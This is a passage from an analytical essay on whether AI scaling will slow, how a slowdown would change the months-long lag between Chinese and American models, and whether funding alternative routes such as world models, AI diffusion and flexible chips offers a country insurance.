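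*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong forum post, objects more broadly that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, when gains from pre-training were slowing, but developers then found reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They may find something else. Even if they don't, and investment stops growing relative to the economy, by the post's estimate algorithms would improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold about every 1.6 years.

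Whitfill and colleagues' model conflicts with that last step, because in it algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less new compute for experiments. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, progress would fall to about a quarter of its recent pace in their model, but would stay above half of that pace under the LessWrong post's assumptions. Nobody can settle this from past data, because the leading developers' compute has never grown so slowly.

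### What test scores can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167 in September 2026. The rise is about 16 points a year, in line with the earlier trend of 15.

These scores are weak evidence against Ord's forecast, which is for 2027 and later. The index also excludes the cost of running a model, so longer and more expensive reasoning can keep the scores rising while each dollar buys less. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks tend to contain such tasks, so progress in other kinds of work could slow first without much effect on the index.

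A modest slowdown would be hard to see. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.2's score runs from 149 to 157, a spread equal to about half a year of progress. The index alone also can't distinguish the two kinds of slowdown. That requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which the leading developers now rarely disclose.

### What a slowdown would do to the gap

In the lag formula, L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g), R is the ratio between the two sides' compute and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. R determines how different their models are, and g determines how many months that difference represents. If g falls and R stays the same, the lag gets longer. The table applies this to the 16-to-one ratio between leading laboratories and to the measured lag of six months. The last column assumes that the measured lag grows in the same proportion as the lag from the formula, whatever has kept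 it short so far.

| Case | g | Expected lag at 16 to one | Measured lag would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 13 | 13 months | 6 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve as before | 8 | 16 months | 7 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms slow in proportion | 5.5 | 20 months | 9 months |
| Only hardware and algorithms improve, as in the LessWrong post | 4.2 | 23 months | 11 months |

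If progress at the frontier slowed, Chinese models would lag American ones by more months even if the gap in capability stayed the same. Early in 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by eight points on the ECI. That gap equals 6.4 months if the frontier rises by 15 points a year, but almost ten months if it rises by ten. The lag would grow gradually, because it is measured from the date American developers passed a given level, and for a while that date would still fall before the slowdown.

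All this assumes both sides slow down together. American developers may reach their limits on growth first, since the leading Chinese laboratory probably has only about 5% of the chips in China and could still take a larger share. If its compute grew fourfold a year while its American rival's grew 2.5-fold, the rival's lead would shrink from 16 times to about six times in two years. But other Chinese companies would have to give up chips, and China's total supply would have to grow as fast as the world's. The limits on overseas rentals and Huawei's shortage of memory make that unlikely in 2027.

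Diminishing returns would narrow the gap in scores between the leader and the follower. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points to a model's score, a developer with 16 times as much effective compute as its rival is 12 points ahead. If a tenfold increase adds only five points, the lead falls to six. The formula still gives the same lag in months, because the follower needs as long as before to reach the leader's present level of effective compute. If scores hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it some months after the leader, and the two would then be level.

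Ord's version is less favourable to China than a general ceiling would be. If gains from training stop and longer reasoning becomes the main way to improve results, a Chinese laboratory could match the best American scores on a few problems by using a lot of compute on each, but it could not do so for millions of customers with a sixteenth of the compute. At Epoch AI's rate of a five- to tenfold fall each year, the cost of a given capability takes 14 to 21 months to fall 16-fold. Only then could the Chinese laboratory offer it on the scale its American rival could at the start.

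Over the next few years, the index could help distinguish slower growth in compute from diminishing returns. If the gap stays near eight points while the lag in months grows, slower growth in compute is the likely cause. If the gap shrinks in points while the lag stays at about six months, that would suggest diminishing returns. Washington's rental rule complicates the test because it may raise the compute ratio at the same time.

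## Whether broader investment protects against a slowdown

Broader investment does little to prevent a slowdown in language models, but it can reduce the harm from one. Putting existing AI to use is the most dependable protection, because it brings benefits even if models stop improving. A small amount of research into other kinds of AI is worthwhile, but a country that moved much of its compute there would probably lose more than it gained. Chips and power plants also offer some protection, since their owners can switch them to other work.

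### Preventing a slowdown or softening it

People who praise China's broader approach usually claim that it makes a slowdown both less likely and less harmful.

History gives some support to the claim that broader investment can prevent a slowdown. Reasoning models sped up progress from late 2024 using reinforcement learning, a method that came from outside language research and became well known through game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go. Hannas and colleagues count reinforcement learning as a success of brain-inspired research, because it imitates the way brains learn from rewards. If everyone had worked only on predicting text, language models might have stopped improving by now. Wide use of AI can also help prevent a slowdown, because customers' payments finance the next generation of chips.

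A new method soon helps everyone, whoever paid for the research. One country can't do much about a worldwide slowdown by broadening its own research. In the short run, doing so could bring the slowdown forward at home, because the most likely limits before 2030 are money, power and chips, and chips used for robot simulations aren't available to train language models. Broader research would therefore do little to prevent a slowdown, and the case for it depends mainly on how much it would soften one.

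### Testing the critics of early 2025

A country needs another route to general AI only if language models can't get there. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues collected leading Chinese scientists' objections to the language-model route and added their own. Many of these objections can now be tested against nearly two years of results.

| Objection | Critic | Results since |
|---|---|---|
| No mathematical reasoning | Zhu Songchun | The best models solve close to 90% of FrontierMath's hardest tier |
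| Weak logic | Zheng Qinghua | GPT-5.5 solves 79% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 |
| No "reasoning engine" | Hannas and colleagues | Models complete long tasks that require many correct steps |
| Loss of old knowledge in new training | Zheng | Developers still have to retrain a model to teach it anything lasting |
| Heavy use of data and compute | Zheng, Zhang Yaqin | Training runs have grown, but a given result gets cheaper every year |
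| No true understanding of the physical world | Zhang | Robots controlled by such models often fail at simple tasks |
| Invented facts, no awareness of errors | Hannas and colleagues, Zheng | Still a common complaint |

The critics were most clearly wrong about mathematics. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only 27% of FrontierMath's problems.

Hannas and colleagues suspected that high test scores reflected pattern matching more than new ways of solving problems. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are a fair answer to this, because CAISI used a version with unpublished questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Hannas and colleagues also thought that language models might be good enough for tasks where people can judge the output, such as cover letters, travel plans and school essays. Since then, two American models have each completed UK AISI's 32-step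 network attack in most of their attempts.

Zhu's position can still be defended. He objected to relying on more parameters, and developers have since added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The critics were right that the approach had to change, but the new methods came from language-model research. Zhu also thought causal reasoning was missing, but none of the tests in the table isolates it, and nobody has reached general AI by any route.

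Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, complained that enthusiasts exaggerate isolated successes and ignore their context, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. His complaint also applies to these results, because the most impressive ones come from mathematics and hacking, where a program can check the answer.

AI's clearest weakness is still physical work. Generalist reports a success rate of about 60% on simple tasks, while a factory would usually need close to 100%. Models also learn nothing lasting from a day's work, and retraining them risks damaging their existing skills. Language models also invent facts. The American Enterprise Institute's summary of a 2025 RAND report compares them to an articulate but unreliable expert (AEI), and better mathematics scores don't show that this problem is solved.

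Language models have therefore gone much further than the critics expected, especially in the skills they thought weakest. The objections about bodies, memory and reliability are still good reasons to fund research on alternatives.

### Western money for other routes

Western investors already fund such research. Their best-known investment is in AMI Labs, the Paris company of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. LeCun still considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion to develop "world models". Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would not have revenue within six months, as an ordinary AI start-up might, according to *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (Financial Express).

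The term "world model" has several meanings. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, reports that for LeCun, a world model lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs in San Francisco, describes models that learn the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how objects respond to force.

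LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts changes in a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel of the next video frame. One network produces the description from what a camera sees, and another predicts how it will change after an action. A robot could then compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. In May 2026 researchers close to LeCun published papers that supported the theory but also showed that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

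Investors call companies that put research before products "neolabs". The table lists some that are looking for a different or much more efficient route.

| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed ideas of its founder, Ilya Sutskever | $8 billion since 2024 |
| Discovery Loop | AI agents that improve the company's own models | $1.2 billion, December 2026 |
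| Flapping Airplanes | Models that need less data and compute | $1.18 billion in two rounds, 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning in place of human data | $1.1 billion, reported May 2026 |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Emulate | World models | In talks for up to $700 million, September 2026 |
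| General Intuition | World models | $134 million, October 2025 |

The figures for World Labs and General Intuition come from Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), and those for Emulate come from Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026). The other sources are Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* for Safe Superintelligence; CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* for Discovery Loop; Ámbito's *Neolabs* for Flapping Airplanes; and Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) for Ineffable Intelligence.

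Not all of this money goes to alternatives to language models. Safe Superintelligence doesn't disclose its methods, and Discovery Loop's agents may well be language models. Excluding these two and Emulate, the other five companies have raised about $4.4 billion, or 2% of the $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first nine months of 2026.

Broader counts give much higher totals. Singh reports that The Economist found 29 neolabs that had raised a total of $23 billion in two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. According to 祁, the Silicon Valley venture firm Leonis Capital counts $94.3 billion in funding for 119 neolabs since 2024. But the Leonis figure also covers robots, AI for science and new developers of frontier models, so it can't be used to measure funding for other routes.

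Chinese investment is also hard to classify. The $18.8 billion for embodied AI is far more than the five Western companies raised, but part of it pays for robot bodies. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that large models still take a significant part of the country's AI investment. Caixin's commentary describes a Shanghai incubator, co-founded by Zhu's institute, as preparing for a "post-language-model era", but one of the incubator's start-ups, Infiniflow, makes RAGFlow, software that supplies language models with documents.

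### A small insurance model

Funding another research route is like buying insurance, because it helps if scaling stalls and the other route works. Let p be the chance that by 2030 extra compute hardly improves language models any more, and let q be the chance that another route works by then. Let k measure how closely the two failures are linked, from 0, where a stall in scaling has no bearing on the other route, to 1, where the other route always fails when scaling stalls.

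reduction in risk = p × q × (1 − k)

Suppose p is 30% and q is 20%, though nobody has good evidence for either number. Without another route, the country has a 30% chance of having no way forward.

| Link k | Chance that the other route works after a stall | Chance of no way forward | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 27% | 3 points |
| 0.75 | 5% | 28.5% | 1.5 points |
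| 1 | 0% | 30% | none |

Setbacks in language models and in other approaches probably have a correlation well above zero. World models and robot models are neural networks that train on the same kinds of chips as language models, and AMI Labs counts computing among its main costs. A chip shortage or a panic among investors would hurt them all. If language models instead ran out of useful text or of tasks with checkable answers, the correlation would be weaker. It could even be negative, because researchers and money would move to the other approaches and improve their chances.

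China's link is probably stronger than America's, because its chip shortage limits every approach that needs large training runs. Qian doubts that Chinese data can make up for the shortage, noting that the Chinese language accounts for only about 1.1% of web content and that Chinese developers still buy specialised training data. Robots may be an exception, because they learn from recordings of physical work, which China's factories could supply in large quantities.

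The table also counts research that others would do anyway as a benefit of the country's spending. Suppose laboratories elsewhere already provide the 20% chance, and national spending raises it to 25%. That spending then reduces the risk by only 1.5 percentage points without a link, and by 0.75 points at a link of 0.5.

### The price in months

The lag formula gives a price for the insurance. If a developer moves a share s of its compute away from language models, it falls behind by

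delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

where g is again the yearly growth in effective compute.

| Share moved | Delay if g = 13 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 2.3 days |
| 20% | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 3.2 months | 5.2 months |

An American developer with a six-month lead would lose about a month of it by moving 20% of its compute away from language models. This delay would not grow from year to year as long as the share stayed the same.

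Broader investment would rarely help, so even a one-month delay needs a large benefit to justify it. In the example, scaling continues with a probability of 70%, and the delay matters much only in that case, so moving 20% causes an average loss of 0.73 months. Suppose this move provides the whole 20% chance of another route, with no link to scaling. The country then has a 6% chance of holding the route that works after a stall. To make up for the lost time, that route would have to give it a head start of 0.73 ÷ 0.06, or about 12 months. With a link of 0.5, it would need 24 months.

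Competitors would probably catch up sooner. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks Chinese teams can catch up fast once someone has shown that a technical path works, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. AlphaFold 2 had an academic imitator within seven months. An American company could likewise adopt Zhu's methods if they succeeded. China even has a reason to save its money, let Western investors find out which routes work, and then copy them, although export controls would make this harder if the successful route needed a lot of compute.

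A much smaller commitment looks better. All the money AMI Labs raised would buy about 34,000 H100-equivalents at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, or a quarter of 1% of the compute in the United States. If a country moved 1% of its language-model compute to other routes and this raised their chance of success by five percentage points, a head start of about four and a half months would offset the loss, even with a link of 0.5.

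The result fits CSET's advice not to move all investment from one approach to another. William Hannas, lead author of the report on Chinese critics, has said that spending billions more on data centres isn't enough and that America needs competing approaches (CSET). A country can afford to fund language models and also fund alternatives at the scale of today's neolabs.

The model leaves out several drawbacks of broader investment. Talent may be scarcer than compute. Discovery Loop has a founding team of 43 people, including Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and losing such people could hurt a language-model developer far more than losing 1% of its chips. A new method may also need a minimum scale to work well, so a good idea could appear to fail in a small trial. If a developer moves chips away from customers, it loses sales that would have paid for more chips. With fewer chips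 for experiments, it will also find better algorithms more slowly, so the true delay is probably longer than the formula implies.

It also treats success as all or nothing. A world model that made warehouse robots reliable would be valuable even if it never led to general AI.

### What use is worth if models stop improving

Diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, depends much less on a breakthrough. Suppose today's models could do a fifth of the work in an office, but the staff use them for only a twentieth. The company could quadruple its use of AI without a better model. Prices would probably also keep falling for a while, because developers could still find cheaper ways to run models of the same quality.

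Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the fullest version of this argument. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he knows both industries but also has a professional stake in their ties. He argues that models are becoming interchangeable because competitors soon reproduce each advance, so the advantage goes to whoever uses AI most effectively. He says small versions of Alibaba's Qwen can run on an iPhone and perform roughly as well as frontier models did a year earlier.

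Graylin compares American and Chinese AI strategies to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds both for a month, or each can catch hares alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin thinks America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by using AI in factories, hospitals and schools. He recommends that both countries concentrate on these practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage the risks.

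The comparison doesn't fit very well. In the game, catching the stag takes two hunters, but Graylin gives no reason why America would need China's help to build more capable models. He has a stronger case for cooperation on safety. America also gets plenty of the smaller rewards that the hares represent. Its companies are about as likely as Chinese ones to use AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more from it than their Chinese competitors. Graylin also makes the American lead look less useful than it is by putting the gap between the two countries' models at two to three months, well below most measurements.

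His military example is better. He cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because approving a model for secret work can take more than a year. Faster approval would have given them a better model without any progress at the frontier. A hospital or a tax office that needs years to change its procedures would likewise benefit from adopting existing models faster.

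However, diffusion does not automatically favour China. Serving many users takes compute, which is why Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3. A stall could ease this problem for China if it made small models more important. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025) describes a future in which algorithms can't turn more data into much better performance. Work on large models could continue, but small systems would probably dominate. Chinese companies would be well placed in that market because they have long had to use compute sparingly.

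Some applications also need better models than today's. A humanoid robot that can work in any home may never arrive if progress stops, whereas a welding robot that repeats programmed movements and a program that reads invoices will stay useful. According to *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), Beijing believes that true dominance in AI will come from machines that act on their own in the physical world. China's investment in such machines depends on further progress. Most new robot models start from language models, so a slowdown in language models could hold back robotics too.

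America can protect itself against a slowdown without copying China's state funds. A contribution published by the Harvard Kennedy School suggests that the country retrain workers, use government purchasing to bring AI into factories and public services, and support robotics start-ups. This spending takes hardly any chips from language models, so it hardly delays their development.

### Chips and power that can change jobs

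America could redirect much of its large investment in language models, because most of the chips can do other work, as many of Meta's already do. If language models stalled, their developers could use the same data centres for world models, drug research or video, or to serve more customers. America has about seven times as much compute as China, so it could supply enough for several new approaches at once.

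Some hardware is less flexible. For example, the slow memory of Huawei's Ascend 950PR would limit its performance in many other jobs. A successful route might also need a new kind of chip. One of the Chinese papers that Hannas and colleagues selected is about a chip that computes with light. If such chips replaced today's, which is unlikely by 2030, America would have much more obsolete equipment than China.

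In a stall, the chips would hold up better than their owners' finances, because the largest American investors already spend slightly more than their operations bring in. China would lose less money because it has invested less, which has little to do with how broadly it invests. Its power plants are a safer asset than chips because they last for decades and any industry can use the electricity.

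Flexible chips also let a country wait before it changes course. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points to a model's score. Moving half the compute elsewhere then lowers the score by three points. If diminishing returns cut the gain to five points, the same move lowers it by only 1.5, and if more compute no longer raises the score, the move doesn't lower it at all. A country therefore loses least by moving large amounts of compute after returns have started to shrink. Waiting works less well if the slowdown comes from a shortage of chips, because there would be none to spare. It doesn't work at all for research teams, experienced robot engineers and factories with the skills to use AI, which take years to build.
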